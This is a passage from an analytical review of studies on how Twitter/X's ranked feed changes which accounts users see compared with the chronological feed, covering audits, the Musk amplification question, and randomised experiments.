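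The measured gain or loss also depends on how many posts a researcher examines, especially for breadth. In the worked example from the theory, the news outlet reaches almost every reader of a chronological feed within the first ten posts. Under ranking, if each place in the feed is an independent draw, it reaches 69 percent within the first ten posts and 97 percent within the first 30. At 30 posts its loss of breadth almost disappears, though it still has less than a quarter of its former feed share.

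A repost involves two accounts, so a study has to decide which one gets the credit. Efstratiou and colleagues explain that in the Twitter data, a repost counts towards the original author even if the reader doesn't follow that author. Bouchaud and colleagues left reposts out for this reason, and Huszár and colleagues left out politicians' reposts without comment. Excluding reposts makes attribution clearer, but they made up 11 percent of what Bouchaud's volunteers saw.

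The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline because earlier ranking affects whom people follow. People tend to follow accounts they have already seen, so an account that ranking favoured last year has more followers this year and appears in more chronological feeds. Milli and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023), by Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich, uses a simulation to show how badly the measure can be distorted when ranking influences whom users follow. A ranking system shows each of 100 accounts with interchangeable interests the most relevant posts, but gives a few favoured accounts an unearned boost. Users follow each account they are shown with probability 0.05. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich measured amplification over the next five by dividing the favoured accounts' appearances in the ranked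 feeds by their appearances in chronological ones.

When the boost had been there from the start and stayed the same, the measured amplification was zero, however large the boost, because the follow network already reflected the bias and both feeds favoured the same accounts. When the system had been fair for the first 50 rounds, a large boost gave the favoured accounts about four times as many appearances in the ranked feeds. When the boost had been larger in the past than in the present, the favoured accounts even appeared to lose visibility. Real users don't follow accounts at random, so the size of the effect on Twitter could be quite different. The direction is the same, though, which suggests that the count for an account like Musk's understates how much ranking has helped it over the years.

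The comparison is also imperfect because users in Twitter's chronological group saw posts that people with ranked feeds had reposted, and still received personalised suggestions of whom to follow. Huszár and colleagues therefore think they probably underestimated the effect of ranking.

### Is the chronological feed neutral?

*What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) argues that a chronological feed is not a neutral baseline, because it rewards accounts that post more often and has no defence against spam. On YouTube or Spotify, a chronological list of every new item would be useless. The paper considers other baselines, such as a textbook recommendation algorithm or the platform's own previous one, and finds that none is obviously neutral. *Lecture II* (2024), a philosophical lecture on the distribution of attention, also objects that there is no neutral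 baseline. It suggests using a scale from zero to one instead, on which a post might be eligible for everyone's feed, for followers' feeds only, or just for people who visit the author's profile.

The choice of baseline can reverse a result. In the worked example, the outlet's share falls from half of the chronological feed to 11 percent of the ranked feed, a heavy loss. But if each of the 51 accounts the reader follows were entitled to equal space, the outlet's fair share would be 2 percent, and the ranked feed would give it more than five times that. Using a chronological baseline means assuming that an account deserves space in proportion to how much it posts.

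Another possible baseline is what readers want. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) examines why test accounts that click on whatever YouTube recommends end up with more and more extreme videos, while records of real users suggest that recommendations are not the main route to them. The researchers simulated 600 users and 600 items on five topics from far left to far right, with a system that recommended what similar users had chosen. When simulated users started with a far-right item and then chose at random from the recommendations, the far-right share of those recommendations rose from about 13 to 17 percent in 20 steps.

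When users chose according to their own preferences, they rarely picked extreme items. The researchers compared those choices with what each user would have picked freely from the whole catalogue:

$$r_{iq} = \frac{\sum_{j \in q} m_{ij}}{\sum_{j} m_{ij}}$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is the value of item $j$ to user $i$, and $r_{iq}$ is the share of topic $q$ in the user's free choices. Relative to those free choices, the system de-amplified extreme topics on average. It amplified them for users who clicked blindly and de-amplified them for users with preferences.

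By this reasoning, both feeds could show readers the wrong amount of an account. If readers would have chosen to make Reuters 1 percent of their feeds, the chronological feed showed them three times as much Reuters as they wanted, and the ranked feed showed them about a twelfth as much.

Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see posts like each one they were shown. Users said yes for 63 percent of posts in the chronological feed and 65 percent in the ranked feed. That small gap doesn't fit the idea that flooding fills chronological feeds with unwanted posts, but these are averages across all authors, so they don't show how people felt about Reuters. The researchers also built a feed for each user from the ten posts the user rated highest. It can serve as another baseline, though a limited one, because its posts come only from the twenty or so already in the two feeds.

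Efstratiou and colleagues respond to the amplification paradox by arguing that blind clicking is not an issue in their data, because the feeds belong to real users whose habits the platform has already learned. They add that each user's chronological feed shows what the same person would have seen at the same moment without ranking. They concede that their results are not necessarily causal and that they can't fully separate the algorithm's effect from that of the preferences it learned. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues concede that their model is very simple. They use it to show that an explanation exists, and don't claim that YouTube works that way.

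Much of this dispute is about fairness, which counting posts cannot settle. A person who switched from the ranked to the chronological feed in February 2023 would on average have seen about 38 times as many Reuters posts in the first ten places, whether or not either feed is neutral. The baseline has to be defensible only if someone claims that ranking gave Reuters less than it deserved.

Lum and Lazovich propose dropping the baseline and measuring how unequally a platform distributes attention and how satisfied readers are. Bouchaud and colleagues calculated one measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, for the accounts their volunteers followed. It was 0.72 for posts published and 0.83 for posts shown, so attention was more concentrated than output even though the most active accounts had lost visibility. Part of that rise is probably because any feed that shows only some of the posts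 will leave many followed accounts with none, which by itself raises the coefficient.

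## Audits that read both timelines at the same moment

The Reuters counts come from a paired-timeline audit, which records a user's chronological and ranked feeds at the same moment. Milli and colleagues collected their pairs in February 2023 and published the final version of the study in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2025. Another team has since reanalysed the data, and other teams have audited the platform with test accounts or later samples of users.

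### How the 2023 audit worked

Between 11 and 27 February, the researchers recruited American adults on CloudResearch Connect, a site where people do paid research tasks. Participants had to follow at least 50 accounts and open Twitter at least a few times a week. Each installed a Chrome extension that copied the top of the ranked feed from Twitter's home page and covered the page so that the participant couldn't read it first. At the same moment, the researchers requested the chronological feed from Twitter's programming interface. They left out advertisements and non-public posts.

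Participants then answered questions about the top ten posts from each feed, in shuffled order. On average, only 2.35 of the top ten posts in the chronological feed also appeared in the ranked feed's top ten.

People could take part once in each of four rounds. After the researchers dropped sessions in which the extension failed or the participant missed an attention check, 1,730 sessions from 806 people remained. These people were not typical of Twitter's users. About 53 percent were under 35, compared with 33 percent of the Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and 77 percent leaned left. Nearly half said they mainly used Twitter for entertainment, and 36 percent to stay informed. Older or more conservative participants would have followed different accounts, so the lists of accounts that gained or lost visibility depend partly on the sample.

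### Fewer links and older posts

The study's supplement compares the posts in the two sets of top tens.

| | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Links per post | 0.397 | 0.105 |
| Videos per post | 0.130 | 0.184 |
| Median age of post | 92 minutes | 899 minutes |
| Median likes | 39 | 744 |
| Posts by verified authors | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Posts by authors the reader follows | 69.4% | 56.9% |
| Median followers of the author | 139,874 | 92,959 |

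The supplement's text describes ranking as almost halving the average number of links, but its own figures show a 74 percent fall. This matters for news outlets because their typical post is a headline with a link to the story. Ranking could be disfavouring links, the accounts that post them, or both.

A rough calculation suggests that the big outlets account for only part of the drop in links. Each set held about 17,300 posts, so the ranked feeds had about 5,050 fewer links than the chronological ones. The 16 news outlets among the 25 biggest losers lost 2,827 posts together. Even if all those posts had carried a link, they would account for only 56 percent of the missing links. The rest must have come from other accounts, which may include smaller news outlets.

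The greater age of ranked posts doesn't by itself explain the outlets' losses. If Reuters publishes 3 percent of the posts available to a reader over 90 minutes, it probably publishes about 3 percent of those available over 15 hours. A feed that chose at random from the longer period would show about as much Reuters as the chronological feed did. Ranking reduced Reuters's share by choosing other posts from that period.

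The fall in posts by verified authors probably reflects the same losses. Milli and colleagues explain that a verified badge at the time mostly marked organisations, celebrities and journalists. Ranked feeds had about 1,950 fewer posts by verified authors, and the 16 outlets alone lost more than that, so other verified accounts, including Musk's, must have gained on balance.

The median author in the ranked feeds had a third fewer followers than the median author in the chronological feeds, so ranking did not simply favour the most popular accounts. The average was higher in the ranked feeds, at 4.9 million followers compared with 3.9 million, probably because of the many posts by Musk.

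### Which accounts lost places

Sixteen of the 25 biggest losers are general or business news outlets. Together they lost 16 percent of all top-ten places, or about 1.6 posts per reader per session. The other nine are the celebrity outlets TMZ and *People*, the satirical site The Onion, the NBA, Netflix, and four accounts for video games or game deals.

For the accounts most common in the chronological feeds, subtracting the published loss from the chronological count gives the number of posts that remained after ranking.

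| Account | Chronological | Ranked | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbes | 280 | 15 | 5% |
| NBA | 280 | 115 | 41% |
| Fox News | 266 | 68 | 26% |
| Associated Press | 251 | 37 | 15% |
| IGN (games news) | 204 | 56 | 27% |
| videogamedeals | 185 | 29 | 16% |
| The Onion | 148 | 12 | 8% |
| Barstool Sports | 128 | 134 | 105% |
| PlayStation | 127 | 20 | 16% |
| The Guardian | 122 | 5 | 4% |

Among the 11 news outlets with both counts available, 17 percent of posts survived, compared with 22 percent for the four deal and games accounts and 49 percent for the NBA and NFL combined. News outlets did about as badly as the deal and games accounts, which suggests that being news was not the main reason they lost posts. The sports leagues did much better, so posting often did not lead to the same loss for every account.

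All these accounts came from the top of the chronological list, which exaggerates their losses. An account can get there partly by luck, for instance by posting just before many participants took part, and will then usually do worse on any second measure. This affects news and non-news accounts alike, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them.

The list of losers also seems to be missing FatKidDeals. The account had 407 posts in the chronological feeds but isn't among the 25 most common accounts in the ranked feeds, the last of which had 79. It must therefore have lost at least 328 posts, which would be the third-largest loss. The supplement doesn't explain the omission. Including the account would strengthen the case that deal accounts and news outlets lost visibility for similar reasons.

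Milli and colleagues write that news outlets lost the most visibility "likely because" they post more often than ordinary accounts, but the researchers did not test this explanation. They counted how many of each account's posts reached participants, not how many it published, and they didn't compare frequent and infrequent posters. An account can have a high count in the chronological timeline because it posts often or because many participants follow it.

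The best direct evidence on posting rate is still the crowdsourced audit by Bouchaud and colleagues, in which posts by accounts that averaged more than ten posts a day were 22 percent less likely than average to appear. This supports the idea that frequent posting reduces visibility, but the effect is far smaller than the 74 to 97 percent losses of the New York Times and Reuters. Either something else contributed or the ranking reduced these outlets' visibility much more than that of the typical frequent poster.

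### Counting readers instead of posts

Efstratiou and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings in December 2025, counting how many participants saw each account at least once. They used every post the extension and the programming interface had captured, an average of about 59 per feed. They formed a politically balanced group of 376 people by matching left- and right-leaning participants on race, gender, education, age, income and reason for using Twitter. The results were largely the same with the full sample.

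Musk's account gained the most readers, with 85 more people seeing it in the ranked feeds. The commentators hodgetwins (39 more), stillgray (37) and Jack Posobiec (32) came next, followed by fasc1nate and DailyLoud. The Onion lost the most readers (43), followed by the Associated Press (40), the *New York Times* (33), BBC World (30), Netflix (29), the *Washington Post* and Reuters (27 each), the White House (25) and the broadcaster NPR (23). CNN and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, tied for the tenth-largest loss.

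Reuters supplied more posts than any other account in the chronological top tens, but it isn't among the ten accounts that reached the most people, the last of which reached 32. It lost 27 readers, so it must have started with between 27 and 32 and ended with no more than five. A small group of readers was apparently seeing Reuters many times over, which is consistent with flooding. The New York Times had almost as many posts but reached 56 people.

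#### How much the shorter ranked feeds matter

Because the ranked feeds in this data are shorter, part of these losses would have happened even if ranking had favoured no accounts. The researchers counted 31,900 pairs of a participant and an account that participant saw in the chronological feeds, and 17,700 in the ranked ones. They acknowledge the effect in a figure caption in the appendix.

Multiplying each account's number of chronological readers by 0.555 (17,700/31,900) gives a rough estimate of how many would have remained if only the length of the feed had changed.

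| Account | Readers, chronological | Expected from shorter feeds alone | Readers, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 56 | 31 | 23 |
| Associated Press | 52 | 29 | 12 |
| The Onion | 46 | 26 | 3 |
| CNN | 46 | 26 | 23 |
| Washington Post | 42 | 23 | 15 |
| BBC World | 37 | 21 | 7 |
| Jack Posobiec | 31 | 17 | 63 |
| hodgetwins | 11 | 6 | 50 |

The first six accounts lost 196 readers in total, and the shorter feeds could explain about 124 of those, or 63 percent. The raw losses are therefore inflated and the commentators' gains understated, but all six accounts still did worse than expected.

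The correction probably understates how much of the outlets' loss is due to ranking. Halving a feed removes some of a frequent poster's posts but often leaves at least one, so an outlet that posts all day should lose a smaller proportion of its readers than an account that posts once. The expected figures for the outlets should therefore be higher.

#### Centralization and Musk

The researchers also report that attention was more concentrated in the ranked feeds. They measured this with centralization, which is 0 when every account reaches the same number of people and approaches 1 when one account reaches everyone and the others reach almost nobody. Centralization was 0.24 in the chronological feeds and 0.46 in the ranked ones.

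With thousands of accounts and only 376 readers, the formula reduces to roughly

$$\frac{k_{\max} - \bar k}{N}$$

Here $k_{\max}$ is the number of people the most widely seen account reached, $\bar k$ is the average number per account and $N$ is the number of participants. Musk reached 94 people in the chronological feeds and 179 in the ranked ones, and the average account reached about 1.5 in both. These figures give 0.25 and 0.47, close to the published values.

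The rise in centralization therefore comes almost entirely from more people seeing Musk. Without him, the president's account would have been the most widely seen in both feeds, and centralization would not have risen (about 0.19 in the chronological feeds and 0.18 in the ranked ones). Efstratiou and colleagues say that Musk was likely the main driver of the increase. By this measure, the data don't show that ranking generally concentrates attention on a small elite.

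### What went with gains and losses

The researchers used a regression to find out which kinds of account gained or lost readers. They included the 2,667 accounts that at least three of the 376 participants followed, and capped the most extreme 1 percent of changes in readership at each end so that accounts like Musk's would not dominate the results.

The regression's 13 predictors together explained about 26 percent of the variation. They covered the account's follower count, verification type (three variables) and political leaning (two), the share of its posts that were political, and the share that were agitating. The others were whether Musk had replied to or reposted the account since buying Twitter, and how often it used links, photos, videos and GIFs.

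Frequent use of links was more strongly associated with losing readers than any other kind of media, while video was not associated with a loss. Accounts with the older form of verification, for businesses and governments, lost readers compared with unverified accounts. Neither a badge bought through Twitter Blue nor the number of followers made a detectable difference. Accounts that posted more about politics lost readers, but those that posted more agitating material gained them.

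In this study, an agitating post is one that stirs up conflict. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, labelled the posts from their text alone. Compared with one researcher's independent labels for 200 posts, the model's labels had an F1 score of 0.7, on a scale of accuracy from 0 to 1. That is good enough for averages, but many labels on individual posts will be wrong.

Accounts that post about politics also tend to stir up conflict (the correlation is 0.61), but the regression estimates the two effects separately. An account that covers politics calmly tends to lose readers, and one that stirs up conflict tends to gain them. On average, 4 percent of a business-verified account's posts were agitating, compared with about 20 percent for unverified accounts and subscribers. This fits what happened to the newspapers, though the researchers did not analyse newspapers as a separate group.

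Attention from Musk was associated with the largest gain in visibility. Accounts he had interacted with reached 1.5 more people in the ranked feeds than similar accounts he had not, or about four more per thousand readers. This is a large difference, nearly a full standard deviation. Musk's attention may not have caused it, since he could have been replying to accounts that ranking was already showing widely, perhaps including in his own feed. The 217 accounts also posted more agitating material than a random sample of the others, and twice as many of them leaned right as chance would predict.

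The paper's main result is that right-leaning accounts no longer have an advantage over neutral ones once the regression takes these traits into account. This suggests that their advantage came from how they behaved and who paid attention to them. But left-leaning accounts still did worse than neutral ones. The researchers classified accounts by the politics of the participants who followed them, so a newspaper with mostly left-leaning followers in the sample would count as left-leaning. Part of the apparent penalty on left-leaning accounts may therefore be a penalty on newspapers.

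#### What the regression leaves out

Posting rate is not among the 13 predictors, so the regression can't test whether outlets lose visibility because they post often. Leaving it out could also affect the other results. Business accounts and accounts that mostly share links probably post more than average, so some of the loss associated with links and verification may come from frequent posting. Equally, frequent posters may lose readers because so many of their posts are links. Separating the two effects would require each account's total number of posts.

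The length of the ranked feeds causes a second problem. If they had been 45 percent shorter than the chronological feeds but otherwise identical, an account that reached 40 people would have lost 18 of them, and an account that reached four would have lost about two. Any trait common among widely seen accounts would appear to cause losses. The regression controls for an account's total Twitter followers but not for how many participants saw it in the chronological feeds, so it could overstate the penalty on business and government accounts.

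The restriction to accounts with at least three followers in the sample also excludes most small accounts that the ranked feed showed to strangers. The regression is therefore better evidence of why established accounts lost visibility than of why unknown accounts gained it.

The government result also conflicts with the earlier experiment by Huszár and colleagues, which found that ranking generally helped politicians. Efstratiou and colleagues suggest the difference may come from the period, the countries studied or the definition of a government account. Their regression included only 65 accounts with government verification, and the result was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.04$).

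### Did Twitter boost Musk's own posts?

On 14 February 2023, during the first round of the audit, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had deployed code to boost the reach of Musk's posts. Musk replied three days later that the article was "false and obviously so". Milli and colleagues say their data seem to suggest that he received abnormally high amplification compared with other accounts.

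Musk had the largest absolute gain, at 1,236 places, and the next largest was 144. His posts filled 8 percent of all places in the ranked feeds, or about four posts for every five sessions.

Musk's ninefold increase stands out among widely seen accounts. Of the 25 most common accounts in the chronological feeds, only four gained places: Musk's by more than 800 percent, the president's by 43 percent, Posobiec's by 39 percent and Barstool Sports by 5 percent. Two little-known accounts grew at least as much as Musk's. BornAKang rose from 9 posts to 96 and HumansNoContext from 10 to 90, and nobody has alleged that Twitter wrote code for them. But small counts like these are noisy, and a little-known account has far more room to grow.

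An ordinary ranking system could still have produced some of this. More participants followed Musk than any other account, he was in the news all month, and a model that predicts replies could be expected to rank someone with so many admirers and critics highly. A recorded feed doesn't show whether a post ranked high because of a manual boost or a very high engagement prediction.

The code that Twitter published on 31 March contained a label for posts written by Musk, along with labels for Democratic and Republican users. Efstratiou and colleagues think the company probably used these for testing and monitoring. The Musk label shows that somebody at Twitter was tracking how his posts performed, but counting views doesn't raise them, so the code did not settle whether Twitter boosted his posts.

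Timing could provide a better test. The recordings span 17 days, so a sudden jump in the number of timeline places Musk's posts took that didn't coincide with unusual posts would point to a change in the system. But neither team reports daily counts for him. The evidence supports the claim that his posts got exceptional reach, but it doesn't show whether Twitter deliberately boosted them.

### Audits with test accounts

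*More Accounts, Fewer Links*, published by Bandy and Diakopoulos in 2021, was an early audit of this kind. It compared the ranked and chronological feeds of eight test accounts, each modelled on users from a different community. According to Milli and colleagues, ranking reduced the number of links in that audit too, and news outlets lost the most. Efstratiou and colleagues report that it also increased exposure to niche partisan accounts and reduced exposure to sources that readers across the political spectrum share.

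The audit is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that news outlets were already losing visibility before Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. His changes therefore can't be the original cause.

Eight accounts are very few. A test account that never likes or replies also gives the ranking model little to learn from, so the model relies more on whom the account follows and how other people respond to a post. Test accounts are therefore useful for finding out what the system shows by default, without the influence of one person's habits. For the same reason, critics object that this kind of audit can't show what the system would do for a real reader. Someone who opens every Reuters story might well see more of Reuters.

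Duskin and colleagues (2025) used test accounts to study Twitter during the 2022 American midterm elections and found a small but consistent tilt towards right-leaning authors in the ranked feed. Duskin also worked on the reanalysis of the 2023 data, so the two studies aren't fully independent, though they use different methods and recordings.

An earlier audit by Duskin and others (2024) examined Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions, which affect what the chronological feed contains. Some test accounts used the suggestions to find new accounts to follow, and others ignored them. Those that ignored them ended up with more politically uniform networks. A chronological feed can therefore vary with how an account chose whom to follow.

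For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 test accounts on X during the 2024 presidential election. Right-leaning accounts benefited the most from out-of-network exposure, in which the ranked feed shows users posts from accounts they don't follow. Because the audit did not include a chronological feed for comparison, it cannot show how much visibility any account gained or lost from ranking.

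Together, these audits show a rightward tilt under ranking in 2022 and 2024, before and after the 2023 recordings. They provide much less evidence about news outlets, because only Bandy and Diakopoulos report results for outlets as a group, and their audit used the fewest accounts.

*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared the news in real users' two timelines on X and likewise found less of it in the ranked one, though the news there was of higher quality. An outlet could lose most of its posts from the ranked timeline and still have its best reporting appear there.

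### The 2026 study of values on X

The most recent large audit, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, *PNAS*, August 2026), examines the content of posts. It used a browser extension to record the "For You" and "Following" feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. The researchers matched the sample to national quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, which makes it more representative than the 2023 sample.

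They then had a language model, trained on human judgements, label the values each post expressed. The list of 19 values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and includes tradition, caring and achievement. For posts by accounts a participant followed, the researchers estimated how a post's values related to its chance of appearing in "For You".

Posts that expressed values Schwartz groups as "conservation", such as respect for rules, social order and tradition, were more likely to appear. Posts about caring for others, being dependable, protecting nature, power or achievement were less likely to appear. "Conservation" is a psychological label here and doesn't mean that the person posting votes Republican, although the two probably overlap.

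The researchers then compared these patterns with the values that participants said they held, using rank correlations, which run from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. The accounts that people followed reflected their own values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the average for the values that ranking favoured was −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican correlation was slightly positive.

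Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain why engagement ranking shows people posts they object to. People mostly like and repost things they agree with, but they also reply to things that annoy them. The code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Arguing with a stranger could therefore lead the system to show a reader more posts they object to. Democrats in particular replied to posts that conflicted with their values.

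This part of the evidence is thin. The researchers had value labels for 961 engagement events from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8 percent of engagement events overall, so if that proportion holds for the labelled events, the pattern for replies rests on about 65 of them. The researchers say the mechanism still needs to be tested in a larger-scale experiment. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) reports that Epstein told the news site 404 Media he could not say why the gap between the parties exists. X might have more right-wing content, or Democrats might be more inclined to argue with posts they dislike.

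The study gives only indirect evidence about which accounts appear, because its main results are about values and it doesn't break them down by type of account, such as news outlets, influencers or frequent posters. It supports one explanation for the 2023 pattern, which is that a system giving replies so much weight would favor accounts that provoke them over neutral headlines. It doesn't show that this happened to Reuters.

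### What Twitter and X have changed since

The platform has changed so much that the older audits describe systems that no longer exist. In the table, the changes in each row also affect the audits in the rows above it.

| Audit | Feeds recorded | Changes since |
|---|---|---|
| Bandy and Diakopoulos | 2021 or earlier | Musk buys Twitter, October 2022 |
| Duskin and colleagues (2025) | 2022 midterm elections | Separate "For you" and "Following" tabs, January 2023 |
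| Milli and colleagues; Efstratiou and colleagues | February 2023 | Badges for subscribers only, April 2023; later, payments to authors |
| *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*; Epstein and colleagues | Autumn 2024 | AI model ranks posts, January 2026; less reliance on likes, replies and reposts announced, October 2026 |

The 2023 finding that accounts with the older form of verification lost visibility is hard to apply today, because Twitter stopped giving free badges to notable people and organisations in April of that year. Official accounts could still do badly, though. Payments to authors may also have strengthened the tendency for accounts to gain readers by provoking arguments. In 2023 these accounts could earn little from Twitter itself, but now they have a financial reason to provoke more.

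X may also have started recommending fewer provocative posts. According to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), a Chinese news report on the values study, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the platform had adjusted its algorithm to cut recommendations of ragebait (posts designed to make people angry) by an order of magnitude. The report appeared two days after the study and noted that X had made no formal response. Bier gave no figures that outsiders could check, and the size of the cut depends heavily on how X defines ragebait. If his claim is accurate, the accounts that gained most in 2023 should have lost some of their advantage.

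Frequent posters may face different rules too. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about X's recently published code, describes an author-diversity rule that limits how often the same author appears within a short period. The blogger read the code with the help of AI and did not measure what any reader saw.

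## Experiments that assign users to one feed or the other

Researchers have to assign people to a feed at random and keep them on it to learn what they do after weeks of using it, such as how much they scroll or whom they start to follow. Both affect which accounts people see, and a paired-timeline audit can't measure them.

### Seven weeks on X in 2023

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran such an experiment without X's help. In July 2023 the polling company YouGov recruited Americans who said they used X at least several times a month. After a first survey, the researchers randomly assigned each person to use either the ranked "For you" feed or the "Following" feed, which was still chronological, for about seven weeks. Participants earned $2.50 for using their assigned feed and taking a second survey. Of the 6,043 who started, 4,965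 finished, and about 85 percent of those said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used the ranked feed and 24 percent used the chronological one, so the researchers could test switching in both directions. Among people who started on the chronological feed, they compared those they switched to the ranked feed with those they didn't switch. Among people who started on the ranked feed, they compared those they switched to the chronological feed with those they didn't.

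For extra pay, some participants also ran a Chrome extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The extension recorded about 268,500 posts from 784 people at the first survey and 599 at the second. Meta's language model Llama 3 sorted the posts by type of account and political leaning, and the researchers compared its labels with those of human annotators. The recordings are the same length for both feeds, which avoids the problem that inflated some of the losses in the reanalysis of the February 2023 data.

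| Type of account | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% | 0.42 |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | 1.27 |
| Entertainment | 42.4% | 51.6% | 1.22 |
| Official accounts | 4.8% | 5.1% | 1.06 |
| Other | 4.5% | 4.7% | 1.04 |

After adjusting for differences between people and between the two surveys, Gauthier and colleagues estimated that news outlets lost 15.5 percentage points, or 58 percent. Entertainment accounts gained about three-fifths of what the outlets lost, and activists gained nearly all the rest. The changes for official and other accounts were too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

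News outlets lost about the same proportion of their places whatever their politics, with each group keeping between 41 and 44 percent. Posts by outlets that the model labelled liberal fell from 8.5 to 3.7 percent of the feed, conservative ones from 3.2 to 1.3 percent, and outlet posts with neither label from about 15 to 6.3 percent. Because the chronological feeds held nearly three times as many liberal outlet posts as conservative ones, the same proportional cut removed many more liberal posts. This supports the suspicion that part of the penalty on left-leaning accounts in the February 2023 data was a penalty on newspapers.

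Conservative posts nevertheless made up 17.1 percent of ranked feeds, compared with 14.6 percent of the other feeds. Conservative activists' share rose by 31 percent and liberal activists' by 25 percent. The tilt therefore came from activists and other accounts, not from better treatment of conservative outlets.

The outlets did better here than in the February 2023 audit, where the 11 large outlets with both counts available kept 17 percent of their posts. Those 11 came from the top of the chronological list, and selecting outlets that way exaggerates losses, whereas Gauthier and colleagues counted outlets of every size. They also looked at 100 posts instead of ten, so they could still count an outlet that ranking had pushed out of the top ten. Neither study separates the effect of being a news outlet from the effect of posting often. Gauthier and colleagues sorted accounts by type, not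 by posting rate.

The table compares two feeds from the same person, so the comparison does not use random assignment. The randomised evidence on what people saw comes from the 599 participants who ran the extension at the second survey, when the researchers looked at the feed each person was using.

Moving people from the chronological to the ranked feed cut posts from liberal news outlets by 0.43 standard deviations (a measure of how much the figure varies between people) and raised posts by conservative activists by 0.37. Moving people from the ranked to the chronological feed raised posts from liberal outlets by 0.50 and from conservative outlets by 0.28, and cut posts by liberal activists by 0.23. Gauthier and colleagues advise caution because the sample is small, and only about a quarter of all participants had started on the chronological feed. The results for outlets still agree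 with the table, and they show that outlets regain visibility when a reader turns ranking off.

### Follows that outlast the ranked feed

Activists' gains were harder to reverse because some people began to follow them. At the end of the experiment, the researchers collected the follow lists of 2,387 participants who had shared their X usernames. Among participants who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of the people moved to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed. Conservative activists' share of followed accounts was also 0.18 standard deviations higher in the group that moved, and conservatives accounted for the whole increase in activists followed.

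The share of news outlets among followed accounts barely changed (a difference of −0.004 standard deviations). Seven weeks of seeing fewer outlet posts evidently did not lead people to unfollow the outlets, so those posts could return as soon as a reader chose the chronological feed.

The new follows changed what the chronological feed would show. The extension recorded both feeds at the second survey. In the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in those of people who had not, a rise of about 60 percent. The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 2.6 to 15.5 points. The two groups had not differed in this way before the experiment.

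The paper also reports that the share of posts by conservative activists rose 6.1 points, or 28 percent. That would mean conservative activists had previously supplied about 22 percent of these feeds, more than the 15 percent implied for all conservative accounts. These figures probably cover activists of every leaning.

The evidence that people keep these follows after leaving the ranked feed comes from the other comparison. Participants who started on the ranked feed and moved to the chronological one followed about as many activists and conservative accounts after seven weeks as those who stayed. According to the Nature Asia press release *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), the effects of ranking persist even after users return to a chronological feed. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because the researchers never moved anyone to the ranked feed and then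 back. The claim is still plausible, because a follow stays in place until someone cancels it, and participants did not cancel many during seven weeks without ranking.

A similar asymmetry appeared in political opinions. People moved to the ranked feed shifted towards conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations, while people moved off it did not shift detectably. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people keep following accounts they followed while using the ranked feed. They concede that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from others in ways they couldn't measure, although adjusting for age, education, race and other recorded traits did not change the result.

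Comparing the two feeds therefore understates how much activists have gained from ranking, because the baseline already includes some of that gain. This experiment shows no sign of a similar distortion for news outlets, at least over seven weeks.

### A week on each feed

The browser experiment in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* took place in November and December 2023. It had 243 American users of X install an extension that recorded the posts they loaded. The extension changed nothing in the first week, showed only one of the two home feeds, chosen at random, in the second, and showed only the other in the third. Each person's results can therefore be compared across both feeds, which helps with a small sample. The participants came from Prolific, a site for paid research tasks; 68 percent were male and 62.5 percent leaned Democratic. The extension recorded only what they did on a computer.

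The researchers counted posts that linked to the nearly 2,800 news sources rated by Ad Fontes Media, an American company that scores outlets for bias and reliability. These posts made up 3.26 percent of everything people loaded in their chronological week and 0.94 percent in their ranked week, a fall of 71 percent.

In the first week, when people could use X as they liked, the gap was 7.5 percent in the chronological feed compared with 1.6 percent in the ranked one. The later figures are lower partly because they include posts on profiles, search results and other pages. Those pages supplied two-thirds of what people saw in the first week, and only 1 percent of the posts there had a news link.

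People loaded an estimated 709 fewer posts in their chronological week than in their ranked week, a large gap given that they averaged about 1,100 posts a week over the two assigned weeks. An outlet could lose feed share under ranking and still gain views, because people scroll further. In this experiment, people would have had to load about three and a half times as many posts in the ranked week to make up for the lower share of news links, but they loaded perhaps twice as many. The researchers estimated that each person got about 30 more posts with news links in the chronological week.

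The "higher quality" in the title means that the news in the ranked week was less partisan. Ad Fontes scores outlets from −42 (most left-leaning) to +42 (most right-leaning), and puts the *New York Times* at about −8. In their chronological week, people saw sources that were on average 1.2 points further from the centre, and that were more likely to match their own politics. The researchers had predicted the opposite on both counts. They suggest that news shared by the people someone follows is closer to that person's views than news chosen by X's algorithm.

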